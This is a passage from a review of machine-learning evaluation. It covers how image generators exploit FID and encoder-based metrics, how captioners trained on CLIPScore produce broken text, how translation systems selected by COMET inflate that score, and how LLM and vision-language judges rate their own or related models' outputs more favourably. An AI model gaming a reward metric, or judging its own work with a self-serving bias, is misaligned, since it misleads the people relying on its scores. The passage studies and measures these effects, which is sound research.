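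Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs, following a run's progress and comparing settings of the same model. FID can mislead when the two generators being compared differ greatly in architecture or training, as they usually do on a leaderboard.

### Training a generator on its own metric

Until recently, training a large generator directly on FID was impractical because the metric needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance. Each step updates these averages with 1,024 new images and adjusts the generator using those images alone.

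After further training on Inception's features, their best generators reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, because FID compares them with the training photographs and the two sets differ slightly. By this measure, the generated images resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do, because the further training moved the mean and covariance of the generated images' Inception features towards those of the training photographs.

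Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine images. The generators in this study had trained on three encoders, and the best had an FID of 0.77. Voters preferred the retrained generators' images to the originals', but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of one generator on different encoders and scored each version with all the encoders. Distances differ greatly in scale between encoders, so they divided each distance by the one the same encoder gives for real validation photographs. A score of 1 therefore means that the generated images are as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are.

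| Encoder used in training | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 4.89 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 7.71 |

DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and SigLIP 2 on images with text. On each of the three training encoders, the version trained with that encoder scores best. CLIP was not used to train any version, and CLIP scores rank the three trained versions in the opposite order from FID. The version trained with SigLIP 2 has the best CLIP score but the worst FID in the table, worse than the original generator's. Yang and colleagues thought that the versions trained with newer encoders also rendered objects better than the version with the lowest FID.

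Training on Inception improved all the scores in the table and made the images look better. But optimising Inception-based scores further, in a stress test with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, gave the images unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. FID was 2.09, still better than the original generator's 3.31, while the average score over six encoders worsened from 13.70 to 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this "Fréchet hacking" and give two further examples. In one, they left a generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. In the other, they continued to train a generator on Inception's features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

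In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether DINOv2, a more modern encoder than the 2015 Inception network, is harder to score well on without realistic images. They took one of the best generators that Yang and colleagues had produced and trained it for another 1,000 steps on DINOv2's features alone.

Feng and colleagues measured the result with a sliced Wasserstein distance instead of a Fréchet distance. They projected both sets of embeddings onto many random directions, sorted the values along each direction, and compared values of the same rank. This distance can therefore detect differences in shape that means and covariances miss. They also divided it by the same distance for real validation photographs.

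The DINOv2 score fell from 1.81 to 1.01, close to the 1.00 of real photographs. Some images, such as those of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but images of a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys. These selected examples do not show how common such flaws were, but they do show that a near-perfect DINOv2 score does not guarantee realism.

A separate, shorter experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on DINOv2 alone lowered the DINOv2 score from 1.93 to 1.25, but the average score across 14 encoders fell only from 2.09 to 2.01. More than half of that drop came from DINOv2 itself, which is one of the 14.

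### What makes a second encoder an independent check

A second encoder is useful as a check if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. The selection experiments on StyleGAN2 suggest that sharing class labels matters more than sharing training images. ResNet-50 has a different architecture from Inception but learned the same classes from the same photographs, and much of the false improvement also appeared in distances computed with it. Far less appeared with SwAV, which learned from ImageNet's photographs without the class labels. On four of the five image collections, the improvement was smallest with CLIP, which was trained on neither the photographs nor the labels. The exception was cats, where the CLIP distance fell by 10.7% and the SwAV distance by 9.4%.

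Two encoders can also be too similar because they come from the same model family. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained generators using encoders that imitated either Inception or DINOv3. They left DINOv2 out of their main comparison because it is DINOv3's predecessor, and used CLIP as the independent evaluator. The table also includes masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Lower values are better for both FID and the CLIP distance.

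| Encoder used in training | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134.56 | 195.85 |
| Imitation of Inception | 4.88 | 78.19 |
| Imitation of DINOv3 | 3.60 | 17.07 |
| Masked autoencoder, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 25.87 |
| Masked autoencoder, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 31.02 |

FID ranks the generator trained with the imitation of Inception above the one trained with 75% of each image hidden. CLIP reverses this ranking by a wide margin, and Van Assel and colleagues' samples support CLIP's ranking.

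The table also contains evidence that sharing an encoder with the evaluator doesn't always give the best score. Two generators trained on other encoders got a better FID than the one trained on the imitation of Inception. Van Assel and colleagues attribute this to noise. Training compares small batches of images, and the result varies more from batch to batch with Inception's features, so the generator gets a less reliable signal.

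They also propose measuring how closely two encoders are related by fitting a linear formula that predicts one encoder's features from the other's, then testing it on new images. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in those features that the formula predicts, so 1 means perfect prediction. The imitation of Inception predicted Inception's features with an $R^2$ of 0.46, compared with 0.12 for the masked autoencoder with 75% masking.

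A high $R^2$ is a good reason to reject an encoder as an independent check, but a low $R^2$ is weaker evidence of independence because a linear fit can miss a nonlinear relation. Two encoders may also fail to encode the same property, such as the arrangement of typewriter keys, and comparing their features will not reveal this.

A generator can use an encoder in training without gaining an unfair advantage. Feng and colleagues report results for the generator SiT-XL/2 with and without REPA, a method that aligns a generator's internal features with DINOv2's during otherwise ordinary training. The version with REPA scores 20% lower (better) on DINOv2, but also 18% lower on SigLIP 2 and 12% lower on a masked autoencoder. A gain that appears with such different encoders is probably a real improvement. Training directly on the evaluator's distance gives gains that are much more uneven across encoders.

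An independent encoder can also be biased. Feng and colleagues included among their checking encoders the autoencoder from the image generator FLUX, which was trained to compress and reconstruct images. On this encoder the generator MAR-H scores 0.48, meaning that its images measure about twice as close to the training photographs as other real photographs do, although its average over 14 encoders is a mediocre 3.87. MAR-H also produces its images through an autoencoder, so the two may smooth away the same details. If so, the evaluator would again be biased towards a generator with a similar component.

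### Panels of six and fourteen encoders

Because every encoder has blind spots, Yang and colleagues proposed averaging the scores from six: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. They scale each score as before, so that real validation photographs get 1. The generator with an FID of 0.77, apparently better than real photographs, has an average score of 1.89, which is consistent with the voters' judgment that its images still fall short of photographs.

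Even with equal weights, some encoders affect the panel average more than others. For the original generator in the earlier table, the average is 13.70, and SigLIP 2 and CLIP together contribute two thirds of it. A modest relative improvement on SigLIP 2 would change the average much more than a large one on Inception, which would barely change it.

A generator can also over-fit a panel of encoders, or just the ones used in training. Yang and colleagues trained their main generators on three of the six encoders (SigLIP 2, Inception and the masked autoencoder), leaving ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP as held-out evaluators. Gao and colleagues reported a separate average for the held-out three, so the average for the training encoders can be calculated. The table covers two generators, JiT-H and pMF-H.

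| Generator and further training | Training encoders | Held-out encoders | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H, original | 6.25 | 9.07 | 1.97 |
| JiT-H, Fréchet loss | 0.86 | 4.44 | 0.75 |
| JiT-H, AdvFD | 0.67 | 2.93 | 0.72 |
| JiT-H, MGFlow | 0.71 | 2.57 | 0.94 |
| pMF-H, original | 7.65 | 6.09 | 2.29 |
| pMF-H, Fréchet loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| pMF-H, AdvFD | 0.98 | 2.50 | 0.74 |
| pMF-H, MGFlow | 1.02 | 1.88 | 1.09 |

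Trained with the Fréchet loss, JiT-H scores better than real photographs on the training encoders but more than four times worse on the held-out ones. Its held-out score still halved, so the generator improved in ways that carry over to other encoders, but scores on the training encoders overstate the improvement.

Gao and colleagues argue that adding more fixed encoders may not be enough, because a generator can keep adapting to whatever they miss. Their method, AdvFD, adds an encoder that is updated to increase the distance between real and generated images, alternating with updates to the generator that reduce it. In a test on a smaller generator, an additional Inception encoder improved the scores when it was updated during training and worsened them when it was frozen. This supports their argument, although the results still need to be checked with held-out encoders.

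*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes MGFlow, which changes how embeddings are compared instead of changing the encoders. It represents each set of embeddings as a mixture of several bell curves, which captures more than a single overall mean and covariance can. On pMF-H, MGFlow scores slightly better than the Fréchet loss on the training encoders (1.02 against 1.09) but much better on the held-out ones (1.88 against 2.69). Some of the over-fitting must therefore come from the comparison formula and not from the choice of encoders. On both generators, MGFlow ranks last of the three methods by FID but first by the held-out encoders.

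Held-out encoders lose some of their independence when researchers use them to make design decisions. The MGFlow paper compared different numbers of bell curves on the six-encoder panel, including the three encoders it later treated as held out. It adopted the combination with the best panel average, 11.05, although a simpler version that averaged 11.32 had a slightly better FID. One such choice probably has a small effect, but the effects accumulate if a whole field keeps choosing methods by the same three encoders.

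Feng and colleagues use a larger panel of 14 encoders and replace the Fréchet distance with the sliced Wasserstein distance. Their generator, iRDM, trains on ten encoders and leaves four for checking. Training gives the most weight to the encoders on which the generator is furthest from real photographs, and no weight to those on which it has reached the level of real photographs. In a short test, this lowered the worst encoder's score from 4.83 to 3.49, while equal weights lowered it to 4.06. The averages were nearly the same.

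iRDM started from the pMF-H generator trained with the Fréchet loss and lowered the panel average from 2.05 to 1.30. On the ten training encoders the average fell from 2.08 to 1.20, and on the four held-out ones from 1.98 to 1.54, so the held-out gain was half as large. The four did not benefit equally:

| Held-out encoder | Relation to the ten training encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
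| DINOv2 | predecessor of DINOv3 | 1.81 | 1.35 |
| SigLIP | predecessor of SigLIP 2 | 2.63 | 1.90 |
| C-RADIOv3 | learned by imitating several other encoders | 2.14 | 1.56 |
| FLUX autoencoder | no close relative | 1.35 | 1.36 |

The FLUX autoencoder, the only encoder without a close relative in the training panel, showed no improvement. Much of the apparent carry-over to other encoders may therefore come from their similarity to those in the panel. The result could also reflect peculiarities of the FLUX autoencoder, on which MAR-H scores so well. One unrelated encoder is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a stricter test would hold out several whole families of encoders.

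As a further check, Feng and colleagues used PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer. It scored iRDM's image higher than the starting generator's in 71.2% of matched pairs. But PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, and iRDM was trained on CLIP's features. PickScore also scored iRDM's images higher than real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, although iRDM's panel average of 1.30 is still worse than that of real photographs. Feng and colleagues found iRDM's images hard to distinguish by eye from the starting generator's. Without human votes, it is unclear how much of the improvement from 2.05 to 1.30 a viewer would notice.

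## Captioners, translators and language models favoured by a related evaluator

Systems that write text can benefit from a related evaluator, just as an image generator can over-fit the encoder that scores it. A system and its evaluator can be related in three ways. Developers may train the system to raise the evaluator's score, or they may leave the system unchanged and use the score to choose among its outputs. The evaluator may also come from the same model as the system, or a similar one, so that it favours the system's text even without optimisation.

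Training and choosing both affect the system's side of the feature-bias formula by giving its outputs more of the features that the evaluator overweights. With common descent, the match exists from the start because similar training shaped both the system's tendencies and the evaluator's weights. This case is closest to what Sharif and colleagues feared in 2019.

### Captioners trained on CLIP similarity

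Developers usually train captioners to predict the words of human reference captions, then fine-tune them to raise a score for the whole caption, traditionally CIDEr. References tend to name only the most prominent objects, so CIDEr does little to reward a captioner for mentioning anything else. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) replaced CIDEr with CLIPScore to get more detailed captions.

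In each training step, the captioner writes two captions for an image. For one, it takes the most probable word at every position (greedy decoding). For the other, it keeps several partial sentences in play and picks the best complete one (beam search). Training then changes the captioner's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\left(R_{\text{beam}} - R_{\text{greedy}}\right)\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(c_{\text{beam}})$$

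where $R$ is the CLIPScore of each caption and $P_\theta(c_{\text{beam}})$ is the probability that the captioner assigns to the beam-search caption. If the beam-search caption scores 0.80 and the greedy one 0.75, the difference is positive and the step makes the beam-search caption more probable. If the scores are the other way round, the step makes it less probable.

The table shows the results on COCO. The last column gives how often CLIP, given only the caption, picked out the right photograph.

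| Reward in the second stage | CLIPScore | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Right photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 110.3 | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 38.2 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 16.9 | 35.8% |

Each metric gives its highest score to the captioner trained on it. When a captioner was trained with the CLIPScore reward, its CIDEr score fell by 90%. This was more than a change of style, since one description of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

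Cho and colleagues took the retrieval results as evidence that the captions were more distinctive. CLIP found the right photograph more often from these captions than from human ones (29.5%). But CLIP also supplied the reward, so this is hardly an independent check. Better evidence comes from phrases that people wrote about the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images. The CLIP-trained captioner's captions contained 20.8% of the words in the background phrases, compared with 13.1% for the CIDEr-trained one, and also more of the words about objects and relations. So the captioner learned to mention more of what people noticed, although this kind of measure tends to favour longer captions.

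To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder and trained it to tell reference captions from versions with repeated, missing or shuffled words. The new reward was twice the CLIPScore plus this network's estimate of the probability that the caption was grammatical. They tested only this version with people, who compared captions for 50 images. Its captions received 51.0% of votes against 30.8% for the CIDEr-trained captioner's, with the rest tied. Against the captioner without a second stage, it received 49.0% to 41.8%, which is too close to be conclusive with so few images.

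People preferred a captioner with a CIDEr of 71.0 to one with 124.9. A much lower reference-based score doesn't by itself show that captions are worse, especially when the comparison system was trained on that score.

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, found the same breakdown with another captioner and used its mistakes to build a better reward. They trained captioners on CLIPScore and on PAC-S, collected the faulty captions these produced, and fine-tuned CLIP to match each image with its human caption rather than the faulty ones. They then used the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward for a new captioner.

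| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| CLIP adjusted with faulty captions | 81.4 | 2.6 |

When Moratelli and colleagues instead damaged human captions by hand, repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words, the final captioner reached a CIDEr of only 41.2. The output of captioners trained on the flawed metrics had probably exposed weaknesses that these hand-made errors missed. But the study had no human preference test, and its adjusted reward was trained on COCO captions, which CIDEr then used as references, so part of the gain in CIDEr may be a return to the COCO style.

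Newer learned rewards still have this problem. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) compressed CLIP to about a third of its parameters and used the compressed model both to score captions and to train a captioner.

| Reward | L-CLIPScore | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 76.3 | 114.5 | 19.9 |
| L-CLIPScore | 82.3 | 47.2 | 18.2 |
| Half CIDEr, half L-CLIPScore with references | 77.7 | 118.7 | 20.6 |

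The captioner trained on L-CLIPScore alone repeated words for things in the image, and its captions lost their sentence structure. SPICE, which ignores grammar, fell much less than CIDEr, so the captions probably still named most of the right things. The mixed reward prevented the collapse and gave a higher CIDEr than training on CIDEr alone. Li and colleagues did not ask people to compare the captions, and both metrics in the mixed reward were also used to evaluate the captioner trained on it.

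L-CLIPScore has a τ of 51.6 on the Flickr8k expert ratings, slightly above the original CLIPScore's 51.2. That benchmark could not show how the metric scores the kind of repetition that the captioner learned to produce, because its candidates are all human captions without such repetition. Agreement with people on ordinary captions is therefore poor evidence that a metric is safe to train on.

### Choosing translations by their score

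A metric can also distort evaluation without changing a system's weights. Many translation systems generate several candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is then used to evaluate the system.

The usual method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. No reference translation is available at this point, so the method treats every candidate as a possible reference for the others and picks the one with the highest average score. Take three invented candidates for a German sentence about a late train:

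| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train is delayed" | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| B: "The train is late" | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C: "The train has a delay" | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 0.70 |

The method picks A, the candidate most like the others. Suppose the metric wrongly adds 0.2 to the score of any candidate worded like C. C's average becomes 0.90, so the method picks C. If the same metric then compares C with a human reference, it adds the same 0.2 again. Over a whole test set, the method favours sentences that the metric overrates.

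Pombal and colleagues used the translation model Tower-v2-7B to generate 20 candidate translations of each sentence, then used different metrics to choose among them. The table shows the results for English to Chinese, where the effect was strongest. BLEURT, like COMET, is fitted to human scores, while chrF counts shared sequences of characters. Higher scores are better for all metrics.

| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF |
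|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

Selection by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. A gain of that size would ordinarily mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. The closely related metrics CometKiwi and xCOMET rose by about 0.7 points, while BLEURT and chrF fell.

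Some of the gain may be real, since earlier human evaluations found that this kind of selection improves translations. The drop in chrF doesn't rule this out, because a good paraphrase shares fewer characters with the reference. To see what was unusual about the selected translations, Pombal and colleagues compared them with translations improved without using a metric, by switching from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one. After that switch, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. After selection by COMET, the share was about 63%, and many sentences scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

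Human scores from the 2024 WMT translation contest showed the same distortion. A Tower system that used COMET for selection came first in all 11 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The automatic ranking combined larger versions of CometKiwi and MetricX, a learned metric from Google, rather than using COMET itself, so the advantage persisted under related metrics.

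Language-model judges can have the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, using the judge Prometheus 2 to select outputs raised the average rating it gave from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

The link is weaker when a metric selects training data instead of finished translations. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translation pairs out of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected, but for English to German, xCOMET rated the model trained on CometKiwi's selection well above the one trained on xCOMET's own. In 25 of 27 comparisons, the study's nine metrics rated a model trained on metric-selected data above the one trained on random data, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores could not show which filter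 was best.

#### Correcting the selecting metric

The proposed correction, MintAdjust, uses three steps to estimate the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not been used to choose it.

1. Take translations that the system wrote without selection, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
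3. For the selected translations, discard the actual COMET score and use the prediction.

If a selected translation has a COMET score of 90, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics normally get 87, the corrected score is 87. The method needs no human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues tested it on the WMT contest, using comparisons between the Tower system and its competitors. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 if, for every pair of systems, the metric's scores and the human ratings give the same confidence that one is better than the other.

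| Metric | All competitors | Strong competitors only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made practically no difference across all competitors, though it helped a little against the strong ones, which included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Uncorrected COMET, the selecting metric, did slightly better than each of the other metrics, so replacing it would not have helped here.

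Accuracy rose to 0.8656 when the random forest used only reference-based metrics and was trained on translations from many other systems, but Pombal and colleagues found this combination by comparing variants on the same test data. Rescaling and averaging the same metrics gave an accuracy of 0.8457, so much of the gain over COMET came from using several metrics rather than from the correction. Neither approach can remove an error that all the metrics share.

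### Judges rating text from their own family

A language-model judge may favour text from the same model or from another in its family (models from one developer with similar design and training). This bias is hard to measure, since a judge that often prefers its own answers may be picking the better ones.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how much this can distort a result. They had a judge from each of four open model families compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 judgments. Each family's answers came from a different model than its judge, so no judge rated its own answers. They counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

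The better measure of favouritism is the related judge's support for a family's answers minus other judges' support for the same answers. The more obvious measure is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for other families. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Family | Support from related judge | Support from other judges | Better measure | Obvious measure |
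|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each give their own family 7.6 points more than other judges do. The obvious measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

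The average preference was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues also collected human choices for 400 pairs and added them to a statistical model that predicts the judges' votes. If related judges had merely recognised better answers, this should have reduced the effect of sharing a family, but its coefficient rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so the human choices are a noisy measure of quality.

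Familiarity may explain the preference. The judges assigned text from related models a probability of about 50% per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 25% for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because text that is easier for a judge to predict may also score higher for some other reason.

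Current models show a similar effect on their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked them.

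The differences between judges are large. The average places in the table follow from the study's published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places. The other OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, moved its answers up by 2.22 places, the second-largest shift. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

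Scores and rankings can give opposite results on whether a model favours its own answers. Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. But it generally graded strictly, so it could give its own answers low scores and still rank them near the top.

Hiding the names had not prevented the preference, and revealing them reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 of the questions. The judges must therefore have responded mostly to something in the text. Removing the list of grading criteria made no clear difference.

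The small effect for Qwen 3.8 27B may come from noise in its rankings rather than a preference for its own answers. A judge that ranks partly at random pulls every answer towards the middle of the list, which is 4.5 for eight answers. This moves weak answers up, including the judge's own. Such noise cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges had already placed its answers near the middle.

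A more general limitation is that the study measures each judge's bias only against the other judges. The measured bias would be the same if GPT-5.6 Sol were right about its own answers and the other seven judges were wrong. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, so they cannot all be right, but only doctors' ratings could show which are furthest off. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review.

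### The reply that the judge's own answer may be better

Researchers have tried to separate bias from real differences in quality by adding an outside standard. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract a "gold" judgment of an answer from the judge's score for it. By this measure, a judge that rates its own excellent answers highly shows no bias. However, the gold judgments came from a panel of three other language models, so they may themselves be biased on open-ended tasks.

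Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even a perfect standard of answer quality is not enough to show that a judge favours its own answers. Most studies look for this bias in cases where the judge picks its own answer over a competitor's better one. But these cases often involve questions that the judge could not answer well itself, so it may be unable to identify the better answer. It would then make many wrong choices regardless of who wrote the answers.

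Roytburg and colleagues' control replaces the judge's poor answer with another model's poor answer to the same question. If the judge votes for its own poor answer 39% of the time and for the other model's 32% of the time, only the 7-point difference counts as self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own poor answer | Excess over another model's poor answer |
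|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | multiple-choice questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open-ended instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer significant. Larger models tended to have more remaining self-preference, although the two large models in the table had only 50 to 58 poor answers each. GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's poor summary than for its own.

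*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that an apparent self-preference can disappear after adjusting for the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and for other models', but nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. After the adjustment, ten judges together showed no significant self-preference. The judges differed a lot, so an average near zero does not mean that each one was neutral.

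These results conflict with the family studies less than they seem to. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain their result. Roytburg and colleagues compared the same judge on different answers, which controls for a judge's general weakness. But the two poor answers they compared are alike only in having lost to the same competitor, so one may be worse than the other. If the replacement answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the subtraction also removes any preference for the family. An excess of a few points could then remain even if the advantage over unrelated models were larger.

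The evidence suggests that raw rates of self-voting greatly overstate the bias, but that some preference for related text is real and varies widely between judges. An effect of 6.7 points is enough to matter in a close contest, since it exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, although the leaderboard's win rates are a slightly different kind of measure.

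### Vision-language judges of captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test for captions. Twelve vision-language models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and scored the captions from all twelve, once with references and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a grid with a row for each captioner and a column for each judge. They rescaled each column to the same mean and spread, which removed differences in strictness between judges. They then did the same with each row, which removed differences in quality between captioners. A positive number means a judge rates a captioner more favourably than the other judges do.

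Every judge had a positive number for its own captions, with and without references. GPT-4o's was 0.55 with references and 1.08 without, while InternVL2.5-8B's was about 3.0 in both cases. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which described a beekeeper who was not in the photograph, and most other judges marked it down.

These numbers measure how far a judge is from the other judges, in units of how much the judges differ about that captioner. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is a little above 3. InternVL2.5-8B is close to that maximum, but even a tiny advantage would produce such a number if the other judges agreed almost perfectly. The results show that the preference exists, but not how many places a captioner would gain in a ranking.

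Shared training data may also contribute to this bias. When scoring without references, LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with values of 1.40 and 1.30. The first reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the trained component that connects its image encoder to its language model. The second builds on data from the first one's line. These results are consistent with a bias towards related models, but the study did not vary the training data, so the cause could be the data, the component or something else. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but outsiders cannot check whether their training data are linked because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's.

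Evaluators may favour models that behave like them, as well as models that share their origin. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues in which language-model judges favoured models that functioned similarly to them. A judge may miss a model's errors because it would have made the same ones. For captions, nobody has yet separated the effect of shared errors from a preference for familiar wording.

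A panel of judges can reduce the problem. If each of five judges overrates only its own captions, averaging their scores equally reduces the overrating to a fifth. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted panel of five to human ratings. Its value for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Agreement with people stayed about the same on Nebula (a τ_b of 56.4, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o alone) but fell from 61.5 to 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert. A panel offers little protection if its members favour the same captioner, as related models may.

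The study's main gap is that people did not rate the captions, so it is unknown whether a judge's preference for its own captions moves its scores further from human opinion or whether the other judges undervalue those captions. Nor has anyone applied the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, which here would mean comparing how leniently a judge scores its own wrong captions with how leniently it scores another model's equally wrong ones.

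Polaris and Nebula, the benchmarks on which zero-shot judges now lead, cannot show whether those judges favour their own captions. Both date from 2024, before the release of the leading judges, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, so they contain no captions by either model. A judge could rank first on both and still favour its own captions on a leaderboard of current captioners. Cheng and colleagues collected human choices between captions by 14 vision-language models, and these would allow a direct test of any judge among the 14.

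## Finding which input earns a metric's improvement

A new metric usually differs from the one it beats in several ways. Polos, for example, has a second text encoder, trained weights and human ratings to learn from, all of which RefCLIPScore lacks. Its 3.4-point lead over RefCLIPScore on Flickr8k-Expert could come from any of these differences or a combination. To find out, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, usually retrain the metric, and measure how far its agreement with human ratings falls.

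### What the 2018 paper compared

Sharif and colleagues pointed out that the 2018 paper did not establish whether the image accounted for the metric's improvement. Cui and colleagues varied the context that the critic received alongside the candidate caption, and tried each context with three ways of combining the inputs, but they measured only how well the critic distinguished human captions from machine captions. Image features clearly helped, and adding a reference caption to the image made no significant difference.

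This result cannot be used as a measure of agreement with people, because the critic that best separated the two classes also gave high scores to human captions from the wrong image. The image may even have helped for a reason mostly unrelated to judging machine captions. One in nine of the negative training examples was a human caption taken from another image. A critic that receives only the candidate cannot recognise these. In its training data, nine human captions are labelled "human" for every one labelled "machine", so the highest score the data supports for a human caption is 0.9. With the image, the critic can detect the mismatched captions and score the other human captions closer to 1. This improves the measured separation even if the image does not help the critic score machine captions.

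### Three groups of inputs, seven versions of LCEval

Sharif and colleagues trained LCEval on every combination of its lexical, semantic and syntactic features and tested each version on the Composite captions. The version with all the features had a τ of 0.418, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Group | τ with only this group | τ without this group | Loss from removing it |
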